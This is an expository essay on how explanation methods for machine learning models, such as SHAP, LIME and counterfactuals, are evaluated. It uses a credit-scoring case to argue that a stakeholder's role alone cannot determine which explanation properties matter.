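# From stakeholder goals to evaluation criteria for explainable AI

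## Explanation methods, who uses them and how they are judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that develops ways to show people why a model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recall in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. People had written MYCIN's rules by hand, so a list of the rules behind a diagnosis explained it. A modern model learns its behaviour from data and may combine its inputs through so many learned numbers that even its developers cannot tell from them why it gave an output. Most current methods are therefore "post-hoc", meaning that a second procedure examines a finished model and produces information about it. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small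 decision tree. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer such models where they are feasible, but point out in *Position* that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way.

Much of the literature uses credit scoring as an example. Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's probability of default from their application, and the lender rejects everyone whose estimate is above a fixed threshold. One rejected applicant has a missed payment on file (a delinquency), several recent credit inquiries, a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that she already uses most of the credit available to her. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through a case with these four factors, measuring the score in log-odds, which rise with the probability of default. The delinquency adds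 3 to the score and the inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors. The short history and high utilisation add 4 together, but neither adds anything without the other.

### Five families of methods

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for its share in one output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It builds on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The version that Shanklin and colleagues examine starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values, measures how far each switch moves the score, and averages over every possible order of switching. The joint effect of 4 appears only when the second member of the pair switches. Each member comes second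 in half of the orders, so each receives 2. The output for this applicant is delinquency +3, inquiries +2.5, short history +2, and utilisation +2.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted on £45,000. Everything else about the applicant is held constant, and the change is ideally the smallest that would alter the outcome. Wachter and colleagues add that several different counterfactuals may often help a person more than the one with the smallest change, since that one may involve something the person cannot alter. The lender can provide these explanations without disclosing how the model works internally.

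Example-based explanations point to other cases. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's toolkit of the same name, includes a lending demonstration that shows past customers similar to an applicant, highlights the details they share, and notes how each customer repaid. Instead of choosing cases by similarity, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) traces an output back to the training examples most responsible for it. For a lender, these might be the five past loans that did most to raise the applicant's score.

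A surrogate is a second, simpler model that approximates the first. It is often a set of rules, such as "reject if there is a delinquency, or if the history is shorter than two years and utilisation is above 80 per cent". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which fits a surrogate to the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME generates altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model serve as a feature attribution, so LIME belongs to both families. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the model f near the case x, πₓ sets what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

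Concept-based methods describe a model's workings in terms that people recognise, in place of raw inputs or single neurons. Much current work uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the internal activity of a larger network as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name the features. A scoring model with a handful of named inputs hardly needs this, but if the lender's model were a neural network that read bank statements, the explanation might be that a feature for gambling payments was strongly active. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31%, among 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They also complain that the field has never agreed on what a "concept" is.

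Methods also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as this applicant's rejection, and a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases are normally local, while a rule set fitted to all the model's outputs is global. A local explanation may not hold for the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that is very important to the model overall may not matter near a given case, and vice versa. For example, utilisation may play no part in one rejection but still decide thousands of others.

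### Properties, and how they collide

Researchers judge explanations partly by properties of the explanations themselves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, lists twelve such properties. Six are enough for this section, which uses their more common names.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes or how it behaves. An explanation is unfaithful if, as in an example from Martens and colleagues, the lender cites "employment stability" but the model has no such input. Stability is how little an explanation changes between similar cases or between repeated runs on the same case. For example, approximate SHAP values are unstable if two runs with different random seeds rank different features highest. Completeness is how much of the relevant model behaviour an explanation covers. People most easily confuse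 completeness with faithfulness, and the review distinguishes them by comparing faithfulness to "nothing but the truth" and completeness to "the whole truth" in the courtroom oath.

Brevity measures the size of an explanation. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can draw the right conclusions from the explanation, so it depends on the reader as much as on the text. Actionability is how well an explanation shows its reader what to do next. For counterfactuals, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) narrows this to a requirement that they alter only features that can change. For example, a counterfactual that requires the applicant to be ten years older may be perfectly faithful but still useless to her.

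No explanation can maximise all six criteria at once. For example, faithfulness can conflict with brevity. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. If the notice has room for only two reasons and the lender chooses the two largest attributions, the notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Whether that notice is faithful depends on the test, and Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. One test replaces the named factors with the approved applicant's values and treats a large fall in the score as a sign of faithfulness. Another replaces all the other factors instead and treats a small fall as a sign of faithfulness.

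The two tests rank pairs of factors differently in the four-factor case. Replacing the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the score by 5.5, while replacing the delinquency and the short history lowers it by 7 because this also removes the joint effect. A notice that names the delinquency and the short history therefore does better on the first test. It does worse on the second, because the score falls by 6.5 when only those two factors stay, compared with 4 when only the delinquency and the inquiries stay. No pair comes first on both tests. A list of all four factors would fully pass both but would be twice as long.

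The short notice could also leave an error undiscovered. Correcting the utilisation figure alone would take 4 off the score, more than correcting either of the factors named, but the applicant would have no reason to check that figure for a clerical error. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work. If a model applies a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, then when both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, and both would be ranked as having no effect.

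With four factors, full faithfulness requires two extra lines. In a neural network it can require far more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a faithful circuit (the part of a network that carries out some behaviour) can be too large for anyone to understand. It adds that enforcing sparsity more strongly may make features look cleaner but lose information that faithfulness requires.

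Completeness also conflicts with comprehensibility. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values for the twenty most important features. The officer doesn't know what the values mean, can't take in so many, and ends up ignoring a model that would have improved the bank's lending. An explanation can show less to avoid this, but readers may then fill in what is missing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested this for *Explanation Navigator* with a neural network trained on real home-equity credit data, having cut the inputs from 23 to six to give participants less to consider. In interviews, nine people read three kinds of local explanation. They generally understood what an explanation contained, but when they wanted other information, they often invented an answer without noticing. For example, one kind of curve showed how an applicant's score varies with a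 single feature, and some participants took its shape as evidence of how important that feature was.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details that people need to interpret them correctly. Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. In a second study, with 316 participants, people were significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a conversational system told them what an explanation could not establish and then gave them one that could. The nine interviews show that an explanation can be easy to read and still mislead, but they are too few to show how common the error is.

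### Three levels of evaluation

If the properties conflict, evaluators need other grounds for deciding which matter in a given case. The usual starting point is the scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were relying on a sense that they would know a good explanation when they saw it.

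At the first level, which they call application-grounded, real users do all or part of the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they find more errors or discriminate less. An important baseline, on this view, is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. In the lender's case, loan officers would work on actual applications.

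The second level, human-grounded evaluation, uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or identify what would have to change to alter the output. These experiments are cheaper and draw on a larger pool of people. They suit general questions, such as which format people grasp fastest under time pressure.

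The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy measure, such as the number of features in the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure in question, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments with people would be unethical. They considered it an open problem how well such proxies track real performance.

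Researchers have mostly chosen evaluations that take little effort. The 2022 review examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few hand-picked examples. User studies appeared in 22%, and only 23% of those involved experts in the field of application, or about one paper in twenty overall. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify their sample of 617 more recent papers. They found that 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness.

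### One model, four people

Four people deal with the lender's model. A developer built it and must correct its errors. An outside auditor must decide whether the lender's claims about it are true, for instance that it does not penalise women. A loan officer reviews rejections and can overturn them. The applicant with the delinquency and the short history has just been refused.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper by IBM researchers, matches explanation methods to people in a setting much like this one. The loan officer sees similar past customers, the rejected applicant learns which factors to change, and a bank executive gets a simpler model of the whole system. These matches are plausible, but they come from reasoning through a scenario. They don't show whether the officer would then overturn the right rejections, or whether the applicant would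 find the mistake in her file. We still need to establish what each of the four needs from an explanation and how to tell whether they got it.

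## Why naming the stakeholder does not settle what the explanation must do

Arya and colleagues went straight from a person to a kind of explanation. The step looks natural, because a loan officer and a rejected applicant plainly want different things. But a role may be too coarse a description to fix what an explanation has to do. The case against relying on it has two premises and two conclusions:

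1. A person in one role may have several tasks that an explanation could help with.
2. Different tasks need explanations with different properties, and some of these needs conflict.
3. So one role label fits several specifications that no single explanation can meet.
4. So the label alone cannot pick a method.

Philosophers of science call such a gap underdetermination, meaning that the available information is consistent with more than one answer. Line 3 follows only if the conflict is between tasks of the same person. If the only difference were between what officers need and what applicants need, one label for each would be enough. The lender's auditor is a good test because "auditor" sounds like a role with a single job.

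### Lists of roles

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) divides stakeholders into four communities. Developers want to test and debug their systems, and theorists want to understand neural networks better. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, want assurances of fairness and accountability. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output and justifying what they do.

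An earlier paper from the same group, by Tomsett and colleagues, lists six roles. Creators build the system, operators work with it, and executors make decisions based on its outputs. Decision subjects are the people those decisions affect, data subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners are people such as auditors and ombudsmen. Bhatt and colleagues arrived at a shorter list through interviews: executives, machine learning engineers, end users and others. That summary comes from *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, in which Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) criticize all such lists.

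The six roles fit the lender well. The developer is a creator, the loan officer an executor, the applicant a decision subject and the auditor an examiner. The list also includes a group that is easy to forget, the past borrowers whose repayment records trained the model.

Problems arise when a list of stakeholders is used to choose explanation methods. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists mostly ask whether a system is built correctly, and so favour techniques that expose its inner workings. Users and ethicists, they suggest, mostly ask whether it does the right thing, and so favour post-hoc techniques such as examples. Preece and colleagues admit that they may be overgeneralising, and one of their own illustrations suggests that they are. When an insurer uses an AI tool to price policies, the staff who operate it, the company's director and the clients all count as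 "users". It is hard to think of one explanation that would suit them all.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed several of these mappings from roles to needs, including one that assigned 28 requirements to four types of stakeholder. They found many of the proposals sensible but speculative, and they found only a few attempts to check them against what people in those roles reported.

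### One auditor, three tasks

The lender makes three claims for the auditor to check: that the model does not use sex, a banned attribute; that the reasons in its rejection notices are the real ones; and that the lender has treated similar applicants alike since the last audit.

An auditor could get any one of these three checks right and the other two wrong. To check whether the model uses sex, the banned attribute, he has to examine its behaviour across all applicants, including whether other inputs stand in for sex. To check a notice, he has to find out what led to one score. To check consistency over time, he has to compare explanations from different months and distinguish changes in the model from quirks of the explanation method.

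Like auditors, end users can have many different goals. *EUCA* (2021), a design framework for explanations aimed at people without technical training, draws on interviews with such people about what they wanted from explanations. Their goals were more varied than those of technical users and included calibrating their trust in a system, detecting bias, settling disagreements with the system, improving an outcome, learning something new and writing reports.

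A survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports this. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners to describe one recent project that involved an explanation method. About 59% used explanations to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust, 53% to debug a model and 9% to comply with regulations. These figures add up to about 180%, so respondents had an average of about 1.8 of these four goals in a single project.

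### Where the tasks conflict

Having several tasks matters because one good explanation may not serve them all. The auditor's first two tasks show that this can happen even when he uses a single popular method.

At each step, SHAP needs an expected score for an applicant whose inputs are only partly revealed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines two ways of handling the hidden inputs. The "interventional" version fills them in without regard to the inputs already revealed. For a linear model, the attribution to input i is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the model's weight on the input, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average value. The "observational" version fills in the hidden inputs with values typical of people who share the revealed ones. If women in the data have shorter credit histories, for instance, this version fills in shorter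 histories once an applicant is revealed to be a woman, which changes the expected score.

Now suppose the lender's model never receives sex as an input. Its weight is zero, so the interventional attribution to sex is zero, but the observational attribution may not be. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. The interventional attribution to body mass index was zero, but the observational attribution was not, because body mass index correlates with inputs the model did use.

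When the auditor checks a rejection notice, an attribution to something the model never received would be false, so he needs a method that always assigns zero to unused inputs. When he looks for hidden dependence on sex, the same guarantee could hide what he is looking for. Chen and colleagues suggest the observational version as one tool for finding such dependence, but add that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can also find it. He can compute both versions, but he still has to know which one answers which question, and he can't work that out from his role as auditor alone.

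Chen and colleagues also compared the two versions in two tests. In the first, they trained a model on real data from a lending site to predict default, then let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one by one. Predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking identified more of those 40. Neither test involved people reading explanations, but the opposite results support their conclusion that the right choice depends on the application.

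Checking notices can also conflict with checking consistency over time. Suppose the model treats a credit history under 24 months as short. Two rejected applicants are alike except that one has 23 months of history and the other has 25. Accurate notices would give short history as a reason only to the first. To check notices, the auditor therefore wants explanations that change abruptly wherever the model's behaviour does. But to look for drift, he may have to compare notices sent to similar but different people in January and June, and abrupt differences between similar applicants then look like changes in the model. He could smooth out these differences by averaging each explanation over similar cases, but both applicants would then get a diluted version of a reason that applies to only one. The conflict disappears if the lender lets him run the same stored applications through the January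 and June models, so it depends on his access as well as his tasks.

Knowing a stakeholder's role still leaves a great many properties to choose from when evaluating an explanation. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a research seminar where Timo Speith presented a preliminary review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI. Many of the terms are synonyms or overlap, so there must be fewer distinct properties, but still far too many to choose among on the basis of a role alone.

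The seminar's participants tried to narrow the choice of criteria by what the explanation is used for instead of who reads it. For auditing, they kept the auditor's actual understanding, faithfulness, stability, coverage of many cases and self-reported trust, and set aside reliance and the joint performance of person and model. This is an improvement because "auditing" names an activity, and Stumpf and colleagues note that almost anyone can do an audit, including a developer who wants an accurate system. But the list is still too coarse for the lender's auditor. Wide coverage is essential when he looks for a banned attribute but nearly irrelevant when he checks one applicant's notice. Self-reported trust is an odd criterion for any of his tasks, since the model's owner may have misled him into trusting it.

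### An attribution that is right for one question and wrong for another

In the SHAP example, two versions of a method gave different numbers. A single number can also be right for one question and misleading for another. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* with a short algebraic example, which I give here with the signs changed for convenience.

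Let the signal s and the noise n be independent quantities, each with an average of zero. A model receives two inputs, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and has to predict y = s. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly, since (s + n) − n = s, and this requires x₂. But x₂ alone doesn't help predict y, because the noise is independent of the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, an input that improves predictions by cancelling an irrelevant part of another input.

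In the lender's case, x₁ might be the applicant's card balance on the day of the application. The balance reflects financial strain (s), but also how long ago she made her last monthly payment (n), which is not a sign of strain. A second input, x₂, measures only the timing effect, and the model subtracts it from x₁.

Suppose an applicant has s = 4 and n = 2, so that x₁ = 6, x₂ = 2 and the output is 4. The weights are +1 and −1 and both averages are zero, so interventional SHAP gives +6 to the balance and −2 to the timing. For observational SHAP, assume that s and n are normally distributed with equal variance. The best guess at the output is then 0 if neither input is known, 0 if only x₂ is known, 3 if only x₁ is known (half of the balance) and 4 if both are known. The timing therefore adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, which averages to +0.5, and the balance gets the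 remaining +3.5. The two versions thus give the timing −2 and +0.5, although its association with the outcome is zero.

Whether −2 is a good answer depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer may want to know whether the lender can stop collecting x₂. The attribution correctly indicates that it should not, because without x₂ the best linear prediction is x₁/2, which leaves half of the variation in y unexplained. A credit analyst may want to know which facts about applicants are associated with default, and she would be wrong to conclude from the −2 that a long gap since the last payment is associated with lower risk.

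Even if the applicant asks what would change her score, the answer depends on why the timing measure changes. If she waits another week before paying, the balance and the timing measure rise together and her score does not change. If a clerk corrects a timing entry that was recorded wrongly, only that entry changes, and her score changes by the full amount of the correction. An attribution of −2 correctly describes the effect of the clerk's correction but would mislead her about the effect of waiting.

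The example also applies to the auditor's search for a banned attribute. Suppose that men and women are equally able to repay, but one of the model's inputs understates women's ability by a fixed amount. A model that receives sex as an input can correct for this by putting weight on it. If the rule forbids the model to take sex as an input, the lender has broken it, and the attribution is sound evidence of that. If the rule instead says that scores must not differ between equally creditworthy men and women, the lender has complied, and deleting the input would bring the unfairness back. Haufe and colleagues use a hiring model to make the general point that a weight on a protected attribute does not by itself show whether the model is using information about the outcome or removing something irrelevant.

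Most standard methods behave this way. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically how a range of popular methods behave on a problem with two features and correlated noise. Most gave some importance to the feature unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the methods affected.

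Using a simpler model would not fix the problem, because x₁ − x₂ is already about as simple as a model can be. A faithfulness test that removes inputs would not detect it either, since the model does get worse without x₂.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study with simulated data, reports that the harm suppressors do in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. The algebra does not show that attributions for real credit models are usually misleading. The argument about roles requires only that "What does the model use?" and "What is associated with the outcome?" can have different answers.

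Haufe and colleagues hold that the purposes people usually cite for explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, require important features to be associated with the outcome. They conclude that current methods fail this standard. Chen and colleagues think that most applications aim to explain the model itself, in which case credit for a suppressor is correct. Both sides make the standard depend on the question. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator, a physician and a developer who each have one question, and they conclude that no single explanation can answer all three. But any of these people could ask another's question. The lender's developer, who has to obey the law and also keep the model small, may ask both the regulator's question and her own.

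### Describing the person more fully

One response is to replace the label with a better description of the person, and Suresh and colleagues offer the most developed attempt. They object that roles merge what people know with what they need. A model's "creator" is typically an expert in machine learning, so the lists assign creators the tools for inspecting individual cases. An auditor without that expertise might want the same view. In medicine, the "consumers" of a diagnostic model include doctors and patients, who know very different things.

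People in different roles can also share a goal. Suresh and colleagues cite work in which machine learning experts, data experts, model operators and the people subject to decisions all want to find out whether a model is biased. A person's needs may change as they become familiar with a system, even if their role stays the same.

Suresh and colleagues therefore describe stakeholders' knowledge separately from their needs, which they divide into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. They recognise three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is theory of the sort in textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply that theory, usually with tools. Personal knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down. Each kind can be about machine learning, about the field the data come from, or about the milieu, their term for the physical and social surroundings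 in which people encounter the system.

To see whether this vocabulary could describe existing work, they applied it to 58 papers on interpretability. At least two of the researchers coded each paper, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed. For each of the nine combinations, the table gives an example and the number of papers that mentioned that combination. A paper could count toward several combinations.

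| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | the mathematics of models (15) | familiarity with software toolkits (23) | tricks of the trade (2) |
| Field of the data | medical theory or case law (19) | an internal auditor's working practice (17) | memories of similar cases (12) |
| Milieu | theories of social disadvantage (4) | everyday use of AI products (10) | a loan applicant's own experience (13) |

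The papers focused on technical and professional expertise, and only four covered formal knowledge of the milieu. Their coverage of needs was also uneven. Debugging a model and justifying a decision each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and understanding how one's own data are used in six. The papers on these last two needs mostly argued on legal grounds that the need existed and did not build anything to meet it.

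Suresh and colleagues left out papers that mentioned users only in passing, so the counts cover only papers that already took users seriously. They reflect where researchers have looked and can't be used to estimate how common each need is among real applicants or auditors. The vocabulary fit most of what people had written, with a few exceptions such as the wish to persuade a user. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether designers who use the grid produce better explanations, and they call their hopes for better evaluations speculative.

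In the lending example, the grid shows differences that the label "end user" hides. A rejected applicant may know a great deal about being refused credit but nothing about machine learning. Two applicants in the same cell can still want different things, however, such as disputing an error in a credit file or qualifying next year. Suresh and colleagues separate knowledge from needs, which makes it clear that describing what stakeholders know does not establish what they need.

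They are less careful about loans. They would call an explanation incomplete if it left out the social background, such as redlining (the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines). An activist challenging the lender's policy may well need that background, but an applicant who wants to know whether a clerk mistyped her utilisation figure does not.

### Asking people what they need

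Asking people what they need is the obvious remedy when a description of them does not reveal it, but research on software requirements has found two biases that interfere.

People asked in the abstract which explanations they would want must imagine a situation they may never have been in. A loan applicant who has never been refused credit, for example, can only guess what she would want to know after a refusal. Researchers call the resulting error hypothetical bias. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) notes that it is a particular problem early in development, when there is no finished software to react to.

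Offering concrete examples makes the question easier to answer but introduces the other bias. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe how people tend to accept any explanation they are offered, because accepting seems to have no downside. They call this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by Droste and colleagues. But explanations take attention and can add to stress. A lender that asked applicants whether they would like to see SHAP values, similar customers and a counterfactual might well get a yes to all three and learn very little about what the applicants need.

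How people are asked also affects their answers. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compared interviews, focus groups and surveys in an industrial case study. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues summarise the results in *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026). Interviews yielded the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys yielded the most needs overall, with more repetition. When people answered freely and then saw a list of categories, they reported more needs and more varied ones. The list may have reminded them of real needs or prompted them to invent some, and the counts alone don't show which.

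Watching what people do avoids some of this. In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues made explanations available at every point in a system and recorded which ones people requested. Since opening an explanation takes a little effort, people had a reason to skip those they did not need. But somebody has to write every explanation in advance.

Deters and colleagues therefore asked 66 people how they had behaved when software they had recently used confused them, and compiled 17 behavioural signs of a need for explanation, along with 8 system events and 14 emotional or physical reactions. One sign is a repeated error, since someone who mistypes a password several times may need help that someone who mistypes it once does not. Such signs can show when a person is stuck, but they show less about what would help, and a person who receives a refusal by letter displays hardly any of them.

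In interviews averaging 23 minutes, Hoffman and colleagues spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They wanted to write a "Stakeholder Playbook", a guide to what people in each role want explained. They expected everyone to ask for more and better explanations, but only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Several did not care how the system worked.

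Yet many of the 18, including some who were indifferent to explanations, described making an effort to understand their systems by trying different inputs, seeking out the engineers or watching videos. They asked about the training data more often than about the model's inner workings. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people want understanding, and that many have learned not to expect it from the explanations they are given. If so, relying on direct questions can lead researchers to miss a need as well as to exaggerate one.

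The interviews are also evidence against sorting stakeholders neatly by role. All but two of the participants had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things. End users and policy analysts, for example, might both need to know about the unusual cases in which a system is likely to fail. Participants spoke more often about what other people needed than about their own needs, which is a reason for caution when a manager speaks for the loan officers. However, the sample was small, and 16 of the 18 participants were men. All had postgraduate degrees, and the researchers recruited them for their professional experience with AI, so their indifference is weak evidence of how someone who has just been refused a loan would feel.

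### What a role does settle

A role is still often a good guide to what a person can see and do. The developer has the training data and can retrain the model. An outside auditor may only be able to submit test applications and read the scores, which rules out tracing a decision back to individual training examples. The loan officer can overturn a rejection, while the applicant can correct her file, change her circumstances or apply elsewhere. These facts eliminate some methods before anyone has specified a task.

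A stakeholder's role can also create legal duties that apply whatever their purpose. The American notice of principal reasons must be accurate even if the applicant never uses it. In this case, naming the stakeholder does settle that the explanation must be accurate, because the law requires it. But this is only a minimum, since an accurate notice can still leave an error in the file undiscovered.

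Background knowledge is harder to predict from a role. Most applicants have probably never heard of a Shapley value, but six of the 18 people whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed sometimes wanted detailed technical explanations, and not all six were developers. A role gives a sensible first guess, and asking the actual readers a few questions can correct it.

Roles are also useful for finding people to study. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which covers settings such as nuclear sites, still uses the six roles of Tomsett and colleagues. It calls for representative samples of all of a system's stakeholders when designers work out what the system must explain. A list of roles makes it obvious, for example, that a researcher who interviews only loan officers has left out applicants.

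The knowledge grid is more precise for choosing substitute participants. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in some studies because both groups share the same formal knowledge. They would want participants in a study of loan explanations to have personal experience similar to that of real applicants. University students with no credit history would be a poor choice, even if they are easy to recruit.

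According to Obaidi and colleagues, a requirement for an explanation must state who needs it, in what context, in what form, at what level of detail, and how to verify that the system meets the requirement. A role label identifies who needs the explanation and helps determine the context, form, and level of detail, but it does not specify how to verify the requirement. For example, "Auditors must receive an understandable explanation" gives no criterion for judging whether an explanation is understandable.

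More specific role labels would work, but only because they describe the task. Suppose the lender replaced "auditor" with "auditor who checks whether rejection notices give the true reasons". The new label would rule out a method that attributes decisions to inputs the model never received. The task description would rule out the same method even if the developer or the applicant's lawyer were doing the checking.

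## Turning a goal into tasks and a requirement that can be tested

Most goals are stated without a task. For example, a lender may want its officers to trust the model, or want its own decisions to be transparent, and somebody has to work out what people would do differently if that goal were met. Researchers have developed ways to break goals down into tasks, and software engineers have developed ways to write requirements that a tester can judge as met or unmet.

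### Goals, objectives and tasks

Suresh and colleagues distinguish three levels of need, from long-term goals down to immediate tasks. The table lists the needs at each level, with an added example from the lender for each one.

| Level | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand the model | The developer learns how it arrives at scores |
| Goal | Build trust in the model | Officers come to rely on the scores |
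| Objective | Debug or improve the model | The developer corrects how it treats short histories |
| Objective | Ensure compliance with standards or regulations | The auditor checks for use of a banned attribute |
| Objective | Work out how to use the output in later actions | An officer decides how much weight to give a score |
| Objective | Justify actions that the output influenced | An officer defends a refusal to the applicant |
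| Objective | Understand how one's data are used | A past borrower asks what became of her repayment record |
| Objective | Learn about a domain | An analyst looks for new signs of default |
| Objective | Contest a decision | The applicant disputes her refusal |
| Task | Assess the reliability of one prediction | Is this applicant's score sound? |
| Task | Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Do equally creditworthy women get worse scores? |
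| Task | Understand the extent of the information used | Does the model read bank statements? |
| Task | Understand the influence of different factors | How much did the recent inquiries matter? |
| Task | Understand the model's strengths and limitations | For which applicants does it often err? |

Suresh and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve the two goals directly. Understanding grows with repeated use, and trust may depend on things outside the explanation, such as regulation, so neither goal can serve as a test. Yet 26 of the 58 papers they coded mentioned building trust, while only 11 mentioned the most common task, understanding the influence of different factors. Each of the other tasks appeared in eight or fewer.

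The table doesn't include explanation methods, because a method is a means of carrying out a task. For example, a counterfactual explanation might help someone detect discrimination.

Choosing an objective still leaves a choice of tasks, because objectives and tasks do not correspond one to one. Detecting discriminatory behaviour may help the applicant contest her refusal, and it may also help the officer decide how much weight to give the score. A single objective can also require several tasks. A developer who wants to improve the model may need to learn its limitations, and she may do that by assessing predictions one by one.

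Suresh and colleagues suggest comparing similar explanation methods through experiments at the level of tasks, since people can perform tasks directly and researchers can measure the results. For large systems, they suggest studying objectives instead, mostly through observation and conversation, because different people will pursue the same objective in different ways.

Even their tasks need one more step before they can be tested. Three of the five begin with "understand", and an experimenter can mark understanding right or wrong only by asking a question that has an answer. To test whether an officer understands the influence of different factors, the experimenter could tell her that a clerk mistyped the applicant's utilisation figure in the four-factor case, and ask how far the score would fall if the clerk corrected only that figure. The right answer is 4. SHAP gives utilisation +2,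 so an officer who mistakes the attribution for the effect of a correction will answer 2, even if she feels she has understood it well.

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* sets out actions that users may take and information that may support them, based on a formative study published in 2026 with 14 participants in medicine and education. Developers can use these to state which action they expect a piece of information to support, and then test that expectation with users. For example, the lender's developer might write that an officer who sees "high utilisation" among the reasons will compare the figure with the applicant's latest card statement. The expectation would be wrong if officers never made that comparison.

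### Qualities that depend on other qualities

Sometimes a goal is hard to turn into tasks and a testable requirement because something it depends on is missing. In *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) propose a procedure for identifying what is missing. They first define about fifty "desiderata", the literature's word for anything people want from an explanation or a system. They criticize researchers for treating these as independent and expecting explanations to satisfy them all at once, although trust, for example, relies on more basic properties such as faithfulness.

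The procedure classifies each desideratum on three axes. One axis is the target, the thing the desideratum constrains, which may be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. Fairness constrains the system, so a lender whose model treats women unfairly has to change the model, because a better explanation screen might expose the unfairness but could not correct it.

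Desiderata also differ in function, or why they matter. A desideratum may provide knowledge, guide action, protect against harm, shape people's experience, or support a moral or legal justification. Faithfulness, for example, can help people learn about a model or win its users' trust, and these two purposes require different measures of success.

The remaining axis is how each desideratum is justified. Some desiderata rest on measurable properties or formal proofs, some are means to an end, and others express ethical or social commitments. Zhang and colleagues call a further kind "meta-normative" because it governs which other requirements apply and how far. Fairness is partly meta-normative, since several of its formal definitions are incompatible and somebody must decide which takes precedence. The axis is meant to stop people from trading an ethical obligation against a technical score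 as if the two were the same kind of thing.

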